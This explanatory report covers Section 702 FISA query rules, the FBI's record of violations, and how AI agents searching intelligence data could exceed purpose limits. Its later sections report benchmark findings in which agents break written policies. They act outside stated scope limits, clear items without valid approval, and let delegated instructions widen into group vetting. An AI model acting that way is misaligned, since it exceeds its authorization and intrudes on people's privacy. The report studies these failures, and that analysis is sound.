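# Purpose Limits on AI Agents That Search Data, and What Section 702 Compliance Records Show

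## Section 702, its rules for searching, and AI agents

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008. The agencies store what they collect, and much of the later work is searching it. An analyst enters a name or a phone number and reads the results. Two kinds of rules govern this work. Purpose limitations allow people to search or use data only for specified reasons. Minimization rules limit the collection, keeping and sharing of information about people who are not the target, who in this case are mostly Americans.

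Congress and the courts wrote these rules with human analysts in mind. An AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a database search, can now do much of the same searching at a much larger scale. It is hard to test whether agents can follow a purpose rule on the databases that matter most, because those databases are secret. But courts and auditors have documented for years how trained people, and the software they relied on, broke Section 702's rules, and which remedies helped.

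### From foreign target to stored message

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after the public learned that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, as Goitein (2026) recounted in testimony critical of Section 702. Under the original act, the government must generally go to a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), before it wiretaps anyone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. For each target, it must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

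The internet strained this arrangement. Much of the world's online communication crosses American cables or is stored on American servers, so two foreigners writing to each other abroad could gain the protection of a US court order because of their choice of email provider. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes Section 702 as Congress's answer to this problem.

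Under Section 702, the FISC reviews the government's procedures rather than its individual targets. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification, together with written procedures for targeting, minimization and searching. The court either orders the government to fix shortcomings or approves the submission for up to one year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Once it has approval, the government can direct phone, email and cloud companies to hand over a target's communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview from the anoni.net community, gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

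An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) chooses the target and must judge, on all the available evidence, that the person is a foreigner outside the United States and a reasonable source of foreign intelligence. If the nationality of someone abroad remains unclear, the analyst presumes that the person is foreign. Collection is then either "upstream", which takes data in transit on the internet's main cables, or "downstream", which obtains stored data from a provider such as Google.

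Four agencies have access to Section 702 data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reports that the NSA passes on upstream data only after minimizing it, whereas the FBI sends downstream data to other agencies raw, before anyone has applied the minimization rules. Under these rules, agencies delete irrelevant information about Americans. Before sharing a report, they generally replace an American's name with a generic term, unless the name is necessary to understand the intelligence or the material is evidence of a crime. The rules also cover training, retention periods and messages between lawyers and clients.

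Section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans. The agencies collect some of their messages anyway, because foreign targets write to Americans and a target's mailbox contains both sides of the exchange. This is usually called incidental collection. Searching these messages is contentious because the government would need a court order to aim surveillance at an American at home, yet an analyst can look for that same American in messages the agencies already hold. But the government considers the program valuable. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, citing NPR, reports that the government credits it with contributing to more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the regular intelligence summary.

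### One FBI query and the people who check it

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) defines a query as a search of unminimized data using a term or identifier, much like an internet search. It is a U.S. person query if the term is reasonably likely to identify a U.S. person, a category that includes citizens and lawful permanent residents. The FBI faces special restrictions because it both gathers intelligence and enforces criminal law.

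Suppose an FBI analyst is investigating a foreign intelligence officer and finds an Ohio phone number among the officer's contacts. The analyst enters the number in the search system and marks it as belonging to a U.S. person. The extra protections depend on that label. The analyst chooses to include Section 702 data and writes down the facts that justify the search, which must have an authorized purpose, have a factual basis and be reasonably tailored. A supervisor or an FBI lawyer then approves or denies the request. If it is approved, the system searches the stored communications for the number and may return nothing or months of someone's messages. The analyst reads any results, judges whether they contain foreign intelligence, and applies the minimization rules to anything worth keeping or sharing.

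FBI lawyers advise on the rules and approve some searches in advance. The Bureau's Office of Internal Auditing (OIA), created in 2020, checks queries afterwards. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) also audits them and reports violations to the FISC, which can consider those violations when it reviews the next certification. Congress oversees the whole system and has more leverage than usual because, as Goitein points out, Section 702 is one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date.

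Congress last used that leverage in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 for two years. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in it. For searching, the main ones are these:

- An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve each U.S. person query in advance, except where an immediate search could help to avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm.
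- Political appointees may not take part in those approvals.
- FBI staff must write down the specific facts behind a U.S. person query before they run it.
- Nobody may run a query solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.
- FBI systems that mix Section 702 data with other data must make users opt in to searching it, or have other controls against accidental searches.
- The Justice Department must audit every query that the FBI has labelled as a U.S. person query.
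- Certain members of Congress and their staff may attend FISC proceedings.

Supporters of renewal think these changes have largely settled the matter. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes a newspaper editorial's view that the reforms seem to be working. Others wanted stricter rules, such as those in a House bill of April 2026, whose text congress.wiki (2026) reproduces. The bill would have required a lawyer's approval for FBI queries that use a U.S. person term, and a supervisor's approval would no longer have been enough.

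None of this amounts to a warrant. In February 2025, a federal district court in New York held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that a U.S. person query presumptively needs one. The FISC had held the opposite in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service listed the New York case as still on appeal in March 2026.

### The lapse of June 2026

RISAA's two-year term ended in April 2026 without agreement on what should follow. Republican defections sank a five-year and an 18-month extension before the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). That bill did not become law, and a stopgap moved the deadline to 12 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that President Trump meanwhile picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence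 temporarily, and that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. A last attempt at a short extension failed in the House just before the deadline, according to ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026), and the statute lapsed on 12 June.

Collection continued because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any existing order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. The FISC had approved a one-year certification in March 2026, in an order that remains secret, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Some commentators wondered whether companies might refuse to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to doubt that they could do so lawfully: the clause preserves both their obligations and their immunity from lawsuits, the FISC can still hold them in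 contempt, and in 2008 the same court found that directives under an earlier surveillance law remained in force after that law expired. If Congress has passed nothing by the time the certification expires, the government will generally have to return to individual court orders.

In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of the CIA wrote to Congress asking it to restore the statute. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to renew the statute before the new Congress sits by attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, openly gave the reason, saying that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". More than 25 civil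 society groups objected in a joint letter to adding the renewal so late, and they want searches of Americans' messages to require a warrant or other court order.

As far as published reports show, the defense bill, H.R. 8800, has not changed anything yet. The House passed it in July, as House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. On 18 November, negotiators from the House and Senate were still working on a common text. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, dated 4 December, still treats the inclusion of Section 702 and of a warrant rule as undecided.

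### What an agent does when it searches

An AI agent could also search for the Ohio phone number in the analyst's place. The agent starts from a text that sets out the task, the rules and the available tools. The model writes a search request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs it against the database and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, a note or a final answer. Names in the first results can become search terms in the next round, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

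An analyst follows leads in much the same way. But a purpose rule requires a separate reason for each new search term, and nothing in the agent's loop makes it stop to find one unless the designers add that step.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports FBI statistics showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A single agent sending one query every ten seconds would pass the 2025 total in under 21 hours. A supervisor who spent five minutes on each of those requests would need more than 600 hours to read them. Both rates are assumptions for illustration, but they show why advance human approval, which RISAA relies on heavily, is the first safeguard that would be strained if agents did the searching. The agent would have to wait, or supervisors would have to approve requests in bulk or read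 them less carefully.

Agents also make more copies of what they read than analysts do. After an analyst closes an irrelevant message, the only stored copy may be the one in the database. An agent copies each message it reads into the model's working text, and from there the message may pass into a log, a summary, or the instructions for a second agent that takes over part of the task. A deletion rule that covers only the database will miss these copies. Agents themselves are also easy to copy, and a hundred copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to misread a rule in the same way, whereas analysts may misread it in different ways and colleagues may notice.

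A less obvious difference is memory. People usually remember, at least roughly, that a rule exists even after they forget details, whereas an agent may keep the details and lose the rule. The model can use only its current working text and whatever the surrounding software has saved. During a long task, the software may shorten the working text to make room, and a restriction from the first page can be lost. Yet a file of notes about the phone number's owner can carry over word for word into the next task, which may have a different purpose.

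A traditional search engine keeps a list, for each word, of the documents that contain it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that language models also make it possible to search by meaning. The model converts each document and the query into strings of numbers, called embeddings, that encode their meaning, and the engine retrieves the documents whose numbers are close to the query's. A request for messages by people in Ohio who are worried about a relative's arrest abroad could bring up Americans' messages without naming anyone. Such a request might not count as a U.S. person query at all, because the definition depends on whether a term is likely to identify a U.S. person. That is an inference from the wording, and a court might well read it more broadly.

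### Language models on intelligence data

US defense and intelligence agencies have language models on classified systems. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Defense Department signed $200 million contracts with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic's model Claude gained clearance for classified information soon after. Press reports then linked Claude to the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and to targeting operations in Iran.

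*Claude and the Constitution*, a list of questions for Congress by former government officials published in Just Security, quotes parts of OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department that was in force in March 2026. Under the contract, intelligence work with private information must comply with FISA and with directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose", and the department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. So an AI contract already includes a purpose limit. The article raises the question of what the word "intentionally" leaves open, which matters for agents because they could run searches that no one intended. In a court declaration cited in the article, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan mentioned the possibility of "Claude collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended."

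The evidence for Section 702 data is much thinner. The FISC has approved automated procedures at the NSA and an automated processing tool at the CIA, but the documents describing them are heavily redacted. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that both probably resemble a search engine with a language model inside. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on analogy and the unredacted fragments. Even on that reading, the CIA tool organizes data as it arrives and somebody must then enter a query, which makes it quite different from an agent that composes its own queries.

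The remaining evidence consists of plans and offers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. An earlier article, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants access to every model and describes its role in a voluntary government testing program. Neither report establishes that the NSA runs such models on Section 702 data. *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, by the advocacy group Restore the Fourth, is more directly relevant. It quotes a press account in which Anthropic told the Pentagon that the NSA could use its technology on classified FISA material. This offer makes such use plausible but does not show that it has happened.

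The warnings go further than the evidence. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models weaken the rules that protect Americans, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) treats AI analysis as a reason for Congress to require warrants now. Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon, often cited in these debates, was largely about a different issue, the bulk analysis of commercial data about Americans. In its public statement, the company supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The public does not know whether anyone has given the FISC a full description of the AI systems in the Section 702 program, which is one of the questions Just Security wants Congress to ask.

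### A record of detected violations

None of these accounts describes an AI agent running its own queries on Section 702 data. Evidence of how a purpose rule works in daily use on this data therefore has to come from people and the conventional software they work with. Whether a human failure would carry over to agents has to be argued case by case.

The evidence is unusually good because the government has to report its violations to a court, the FISC. The court's opinions are secret at first, but they generally go through a declassification review, and many are published months later with parts blacked out. The intelligence agencies publish yearly statistics, and in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general published a separate review of FBI querying. Outsiders can often follow a problem from its discovery through the remedy to the next audit. Few private companies publish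 anything comparable about searches of their customers' data.

Still, a violation enters this record only if the system logged the search and an auditor looked at the entry and recognized the problem. A drop in reported violations can therefore mean better behavior or weaker detection, and CyberScoop found that supporters and critics of the program disagree about how to interpret its numbers. Outside oversight may also have weakened. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog that critically examined the program in a 2023 report, can no longer issue such reports. The count of 7,413 searches in 2025 also depends on users having labelled their search terms correctly, since it would omit a query about an American that someone marked as foreign.

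## What a purpose rule requires

The log entry for an FBI search contains a name or a number, a time and a user. Whether the search was lawful depends mostly on the reason behind it. Under the FBI's current procedures, a query must be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) lists three conditions for this, which together make up the query standard:

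- The person searching must have an authorized purpose, namely to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
- The person must have a specific factual basis for believing that the search is reasonably likely to find it.
- The search term must be reasonably tailored, so that it brings up this information without needlessly bringing up anything else.

"Foreign intelligence information" has a legal definition, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes in full. The definition covers foreign attacks, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, foreign spying, national defense and foreign affairs. Information about a foreigner only has to relate to these matters, but information about an American has to be necessary for dealing with them. In 2024 Congress added the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths. An analyst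 trained before then, or a language model that learned the law from older texts, would wrongly leave out that trade.

### The same phone number, searched for three reasons

Suppose three FBI employees each search for the Ohio phone number from the earlier example. A counterintelligence analyst found it among the contacts of a foreign intelligence officer and wants to know whether the officer is recruiting its owner. A detective on a burglary case suspects the owner of the break-in. A recruiter is considering the owner as an informant and first wants to check for anything bad. They all enter the same number and get the same messages back.

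The analyst's search meets the standard if it is reasonably narrow. The detective's purpose stopped being authorized when RISAA largely banned searches solely for evidence of a crime. The recruiter may well have an authorized purpose, if the informant is to work on foreign threats, but has no facts suggesting that the messages contain foreign intelligence. Even if the recruiter happened to find some, the search would not meet the standard, which concerns what the searcher had reason to believe beforehand.

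Two searches from 2022 failed on different conditions. In June, an analyst searched for a U.S. senator and a state senator using only their last names, "without further limitation," according to a court opinion quoted in The Hill's *FBI improperly used Section 702 surveillance powers on US senator*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the analyst had information that a specific foreign intelligence service was targeting both politicians. Auditors at the Justice Department's National Security Division still found a violation. The FBI told Fox News that the search for the U.S. senator had an authorized purpose but was not reasonably tailored.

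That October an FBI employee ran a search using the Social Security number of a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. Few search terms are narrower than a Social Security number. The FBI again defended the purpose but conceded that the search was not justified.

The "U.S. person" label, which triggers the extra protections, also depends on context. The FBI (2024) notes in its querying procedures that deciding whether a term identifies a U.S. person may require "a case-by-case assessment by a trained intelligence professional". Software given only the term lacks some of the information needed for that assessment.

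### How the FBI and its auditors came to disagree

In the first years after 2008, NSD's audits found no significant problems with FBI searches. From about 2016 the number of violations rose, and NSD attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. A common mistake was for an analyst to search a whole list of names under one justification, often as a batch job, to see whether the FBI held derogatory information on any of the people. The standard requires a separate basis for each name.

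Someone could easily make this mistake in good faith. Suppose each of 1,000 people on a list has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a relevant message. The chance of finding at least one such message by searching for all of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A person who thinks of the list as one search can call it reasonably likely to succeed, even though almost every individual search will find nothing relevant.

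In an opinion of 18 October 2018, the FISC reviewed the FBI's first separate querying procedures, which Congress had just required the agencies to write. The court accepted the written standard but held that the FBI's "repeated noncompliant queries" made the procedures, as FBI staff carried them out, inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) reports that mundane slips troubled the court less than searches that showed misunderstanding of the standard or indifference to it. The court partly blamed the FBI and NSD's lack of a shared understanding of what "reasonably likely" meant.

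The 2018 opinion favored a simple remedy proposed by outside lawyers advising the court. FBI staff would write down why a search for an American met the standard before they read the contents of any results. The court thought that completing one sentence beginning "This query is reasonably likely to return foreign-intelligence information" would be enough in many cases. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required written explanations. The government appealed, and the higher court upheld the FISC based on a separate failure to keep proper records of Americans' search terms, without deciding whether the law required written reasons. The government adopted the requirement anyway in 2019.

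In August 2019 the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. NSD concluded that only the searches for seven of them met the standard, because those seven had ties to an investigation. The FBI maintained that all the searches were proper, a position the court called "unsupportable". The public version of the record omits the FBI's reason.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) gives more examples. For more than three years, one part of the FBI regularly searched for people who appeared in homicide reports, including victims, their relatives and witnesses. The FBI argued that searches for the victims were likely to find evidence of a crime simply because the people were homicide victims. In June 2020 it searched for 133 people arrested during that summer's protests. The FBI defended those searches partly by citing intelligence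 that the person who ran them had not relied on. Most of these searches used data collected under other parts of the surveillance law, but the government had told the court that the standard for searching that data was practically the same.

The court concluded in September 2021 that the government was "of two minds" about the standard and that the FBI held to an "unreasonably lenient interpretation". Other remedies could have only limited effect until that changed. For instance, requiring a lawyer to approve large batches of queries might not help if the lawyers misread the standard too.

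The court also thought that the broad reading was distorting the FBI's reports. For March through May 2021, the FBI reported more than two million searches about Americans or people it presumed to be Americans, and none solely for evidence of a crime. The court wrote that this "strains credulity". It suspected that the system's default setting and the FBI's broad view of foreign intelligence had hidden some searches for evidence of a crime. According to a footnote, NSD had said its future violation notices would omit any FBI dissent, which would make a similar dispute harder to see in later records.

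Poor drafting contributed to the confusion. The government had told the court that the standard was high and had three elements, but the court observed that the FBI's written procedures did not contain those elements. The government later revised the text to state the standard more clearly.

The violations in 2020 and 2021 listed by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General include searches for people suspected of taking part in the breach of the Capitol on 6 January 2021, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The January 6 searches were violations because the searchers had no specific reason to expect evidence of a crime in the communications of foreign targets, even though the suspected crime was serious and looking for such evidence was then an authorized purpose.

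Representative Darin LaHood said in 2023 that he believed he was the congressman whom the FBI had wrongly searched for several times using only his name. The Record reported that reviewers had found those searches overly broad. The Washington Times (2023) quoted an official assessment of another case, in which the FBI searched for a local political party to find out whether it had connections to foreign intelligence. But an analyst needs some evidence of a connection before searching.

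### When an action is for a purpose

The FBI and NSD argued mainly about facts and likelihood. A purpose rule also depends on someone being able to tell what an action is for, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain what it means for an action to have a purpose.

In her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* and in later work, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its setting, rather than on secrecy. Her theory, called contextual integrity, usually describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, called the transmission principle. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to use the information for treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the flow breaks that norm, even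 if the information is accurate.

The theory explains why a later search can be unacceptable even if the collection was lawful. When the burglary detective searches for the Ohio number, the FBI already holds the messages, and their contents and the people they concern are the same as in the analyst's search. Only the condition has changed, because the government obtained the messages for foreign intelligence and the detective is searching them to solve a burglary. But the theory is less useful to an auditor, who has to find out which condition the searcher was following. It also draws its norms largely from established social practice, and the public has had little chance to form expectations about a secret database.

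In computer systems, purposes are usually labels with no further meaning, which *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) treats as a serious weakness of purpose rules. When a user chooses "treatment", the program has no information about what treatment involves. The paper therefore divides enforcement into two checks, whether the user may perform this action on this data for the stated purpose and whether the purpose can still be achieved.

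*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines purpose more fully, in terms of planning. An action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose, even if it does not succeed. A doctor who orders a test to help treat a patient has ordered it for treatment even if it finds nothing. If a nurse reads a record out of curiosity and notices a dangerous allergy, the nurse still did not read it for treatment. For a 2012 version, the researchers also surveyed people to compare the definition with the ordinary meaning of "purpose".

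Their model is a modified Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of planning under uncertainty. It contains the situations a person might be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and a score for how well the outcome serves the purpose. A plan assigns an action to every situation. Its value is the total score it can expect to earn, with later scores counting for less:

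V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E means the expected value. An action counts as being for the purpose if it belongs to a plan with the highest possible value. The model excludes redundant actions, which the person could replace with doing nothing without lowering the plan's value. Without that exclusion, a pointless search that didn't lower the value could belong to a best plan.

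Suppose learning whether the foreign officer is recruiting the phone's owner is worth 10 points, and a search of the owner's messages with the officer has a 60 percent chance of revealing it. Ignoring the discount, this plan is worth 6 points. If the analyst also searches for the owner's sister, who has no connection to the officer, the plan is still worth 6 points. The extra search is redundant, so it is not for this purpose.

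To use the model, an auditor would describe the analyst's situation, calculate the best plans for the permitted purpose, and compare them with the log. If the description is accurate, the analyst plans well, and the log still fits none of the plans, the auditor can infer that the analyst was not acting only for that purpose. Analysts are often rushed or bad at planning, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof.

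A match proves less, because the same action can belong to good plans for several purposes. An analyst who is curious about a former partner, and who happens to find that person's number in the officer's contacts, would begin with the same search as an honest colleague. Later steps may separate the two. In terms of odds, which go beyond the planning model itself:

odds after reading the log = odds before × P(log if the purpose is permitted) / P(log if it is private)

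If an analyst with a proper purpose and one acting out of private curiosity are equally likely to run the first search, the auditor learns nothing about purpose from it. Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the purpose is proper. The analyst then opens years of old family messages, a step that is 20 times as likely if the analyst is acting out of private curiosity. The odds fall to about 5 to 1, so the auditor should talk to the analyst but still has no proof of misconduct.

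The planning account has a more basic problem when applied to the query standard. A search belongs to a best plan if it improves the chance of success even slightly. When searches use no resources, a sincere spy-catcher's best plan may be to search for everybody, and many of the FBI's 16,000 searches could pass. The account therefore covers the authorized purpose, but not the factual basis or the tailoring that limit even a sincere searcher.

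One could repair this by subtracting a penalty for each intrusion. A search with a 0.1 percent chance of a 10-point discovery is worth 0.01 points, so any larger penalty would remove it from the plan. But somebody has to set the penalty, and the FBI and NSD would probably have disagreed about its size just as they disagreed about "reasonably likely".

### How an agent's purpose can widen

An AI agent normally receives a written instruction that an auditor can read, whereas an analyst's purpose is a state of mind. The model may not follow that instruction, but the auditor can check the log against it.

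However, the instruction may not reach every part of the system. For a large task, a lead agent may write shorter instructions for other agents, which see only those instructions. The shorter instructions may omit a restriction or replace the original question with a reasonable follow-up question.

In this invented case, an analyst tells the lead agent to find out whether the foreign officer is recruiting the owner of the Ohio number. According to the first results, a man called Dan arranged a meeting between the two.

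| Instruction for the search | What the agent searches for | Known facts | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the officer is recruiting the phone's owner | The number, in messages with the officer | The number is among the officer's contacts | Yes |
| Find out who arranged their meeting | Dan's email address, in the officer's mailbox | A message names Dan as the person who arranged it | Probably |
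| Find out whether Dan introduced anyone else to the officer | Dan's email address, in all available Section 702 data | Dan made one introduction | Doubtful, because the search is so broad |
| Check Dan's contacts for anything of concern | 40 members of Dan's running club | None about any individual member | No |

Each instruction follows from the one above it, and no agent disobeys. Yet the running-club search is the same kind of group vetting that NSD objected to, and it has little to do with the phone's owner. A supervisor who compared each instruction only with the previous one could approve them all, but the gap would be obvious if they compared the running-club search with the original request.

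Human investigators also follow leads too far, but one who has worked on the case from the start at least knows why Dan mattered. The agent searching for the running club may never have encountered the officer's name. Searching for 40 people also takes an analyst some effort, even with a batch tool, but takes an agent almost none. These differences suggest that agents would be at least as prone to group vetting as FBI staff were, although the example doesn't show how often it would happen.

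Designers could pass the original instruction, word for word, to every agent that works on the task. This would help, but an agent that reads it leniently could still argue that Dan's friends are relevant to recruitment. The system would also have to require a specific fact to justify searching each name, and send any new question back to the analyst as a new request. In the example, requiring such facts would have stopped the last search, because there were none about the club members.

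### Whether purpose is too vague for a machine

The FBI and the Justice Department's lawyers disagreed for years about what this standard meant. A sceptic could argue that it therefore seems unreasonable to expect a machine to apply it.

The record only partly supports this objection, because most of the disputed searches were not close calls. In its 2021 order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought only one of three sets of contested searches, 656 checks for derogatory information, might be a closer case. It found no support for the FBI's arguments about homicide victims and arrested protesters. The larger problem was that the FBI kept using a permissive reading after its overseers had rejected it. An agent instructed to follow the FBI's 2019 reading could have run all 16,000 searches without breaking its instructions. Who writes the interpretation therefore matters at least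 as much as how well the model applies it.

Worked examples can make an interpretation more definite. In November 2021, NSD, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence produced joint guidance with examples of proper and improper searches. The FBI made it public in April 2023 (Emmons, *FBI Publishes FISA Query Guidance From 2021*, 2023). There was reason to doubt that more guidance would help. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) pointed to a 2020 official assessment that had already described refocused training and new guidance on the standard, and serious violations had continued after that assessment.

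The later results were better. In the year after RISAA, most of the violations that NSD found were typing errors and other administrative mistakes, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The improvement cannot all be due to the examples, because the FBI also changed its software and approval rules. The inspector general relied on NSD's judgments, so the improvement mainly means that FBI staff now search in ways NSD accepts. That is still progress, since the dispute was about what the standard means, and it suggests that people can learn to apply the standard consistently once one reading prevails.

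Narrower purposes would help an agent more directly. An analyst could authorize a search for messages about recruitment sent between the officer and the Ohio number from March to June, instead of a search for foreign intelligence in general. Software can check the parties and dates, so only the subject requires judgment. But a narrow purpose can exclude a useful lead. Several FBI and NSD officials told the inspector general they were worried about the falling number of searches, because staff might not be running searches they should.

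The agent could refer the remaining doubtful cases to a person. But it would have to recognize them as doubtful, and the agent that received only the running-club instruction might detect nothing unusual in it. The reviewer would also have to understand the standard correctly, which the court did not assume even of FBI lawyers. Referrals would also take time to review. At the search and review speeds assumed earlier, an agent that referred only 5 percent of its searches would create 36 hours of review work a day.

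## How reliably AI agents follow rules

An AI agent can break a rule even when its instructions state the rule correctly and clearly. To measure how often this happens, researchers give an agent a task and a written rule in a simulated workplace, then check what it did. Most of these tests involve ordinary office work, so they apply to searches of intelligence data only by analogy, but they are the best available evidence, and several are recent.

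### What counts as a failure

In τ-bench, an early and influential test from 2024, agents served simulated airline and retail customers under a written company policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers must carry out some of the steps themselves. Some of the tasks require the agent to refuse a request that the policy forbids, and others require it to make a change correctly (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The agent succeeds only if the final database is correct and all the written checks pass.

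An agent can fail a task in such a test without breaking a rule, for example by booking the wrong flight. The policies are also only a few pages long, and all the tasks for one kind of company share them. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) object in *HANDBOOK.md* that a model can therefore learn the rules from repeated exposure instead of reading them.

Their own test has 65 tasks at ten fictional companies, and each task comes with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The designers changed names, deadlines and money limits so that no two tasks have the same rules. A typical task is to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook, which takes the agent about 30 tool calls. Code then checks the resulting files, emails and calendars against about 13 criteria per task, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. About 28 percent of the criteria prohibit actions, such as sending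 an insurer a request that the handbook says to hold.

In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 percent of its attempts. The company behind the test has since published new scores on the same page as Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tests of professional work. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 now tie for first at 52.3 percent. Progress has been fast, but the best models still fail almost half the time. The ranking includes only models, so it doesn't show how they compare with a trained employee.

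The failures include forgotten routine tasks as well as forbidden actions, so 47.7 percent is not a rate of rule-breaking. Many attempts also fail narrowly. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9 to about 46 percent, but they note that the missed criterion was often a control such as an approval.

*ScopeBench* (2026) measures skill and compliance separately. Its agents attempted 30 security-testing tasks with and without a stated limit on where they could act. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4 to 32.2 percent of the runs with a limit, depending on the model. When a language model also reviewed the full records, the estimates rose to between 13.3 and 65.6 percent. Closer review can therefore double or triple the measured violation rate. Skill did not reliably predict compliance, so a more capable model will not necessarily stay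 within its limits.

Neither test's total shows why an agent failed. An agent may misunderstand the rule, lose track of it during a long task, put finishing the task ahead of it, or follow instructions in the data instead. Researchers have the most thorough measurements for the effect of pressure to finish, and fairly good ones for losing track of rules. They have only partial figures for following instructions in the data, and they have barely measured misunderstanding.

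### Misunderstood rules and missing facts

*PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes an agent's failure to follow the written rules from written rules that misstate what the organization requires. The FBI had both problems, since it read the query standard leniently and its procedures were incomplete.

No published test appears to give a rate for misunderstanding alone. This may be because the tests rely on rules that code can grade, such as "two signatures before payment", which have one clear reading and so are hard to misunderstand. The nearest figure comes from ComplexConstraints, another test by Surge AI, in which instructions depend on each other and apply only under certain conditions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has the top score, 73.7 percent, but the score does not show whether a model misread an instruction or neglected it.

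An agent can also understand a rule but get the facts wrong. In one finance task by Panavas and colleagues, a manager had to approve any disputed item over $5,000. The approval message for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted it and retrieved every fact it needed, but mistook the analyst for the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

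Sometimes the agent cannot see the fact that determines whether an action breaks a rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built cases in which the user requests an action that looks proper, but the agent's tools do not reveal the fact that makes it a violation. In a search of Section 702 data, that fact could easily be the nationality of a phone's owner. Understanding the rule better would not help the agent in such a case, because the database would have to supply the fact or the agent would have to stop and ask.

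### Rules lost during a long task

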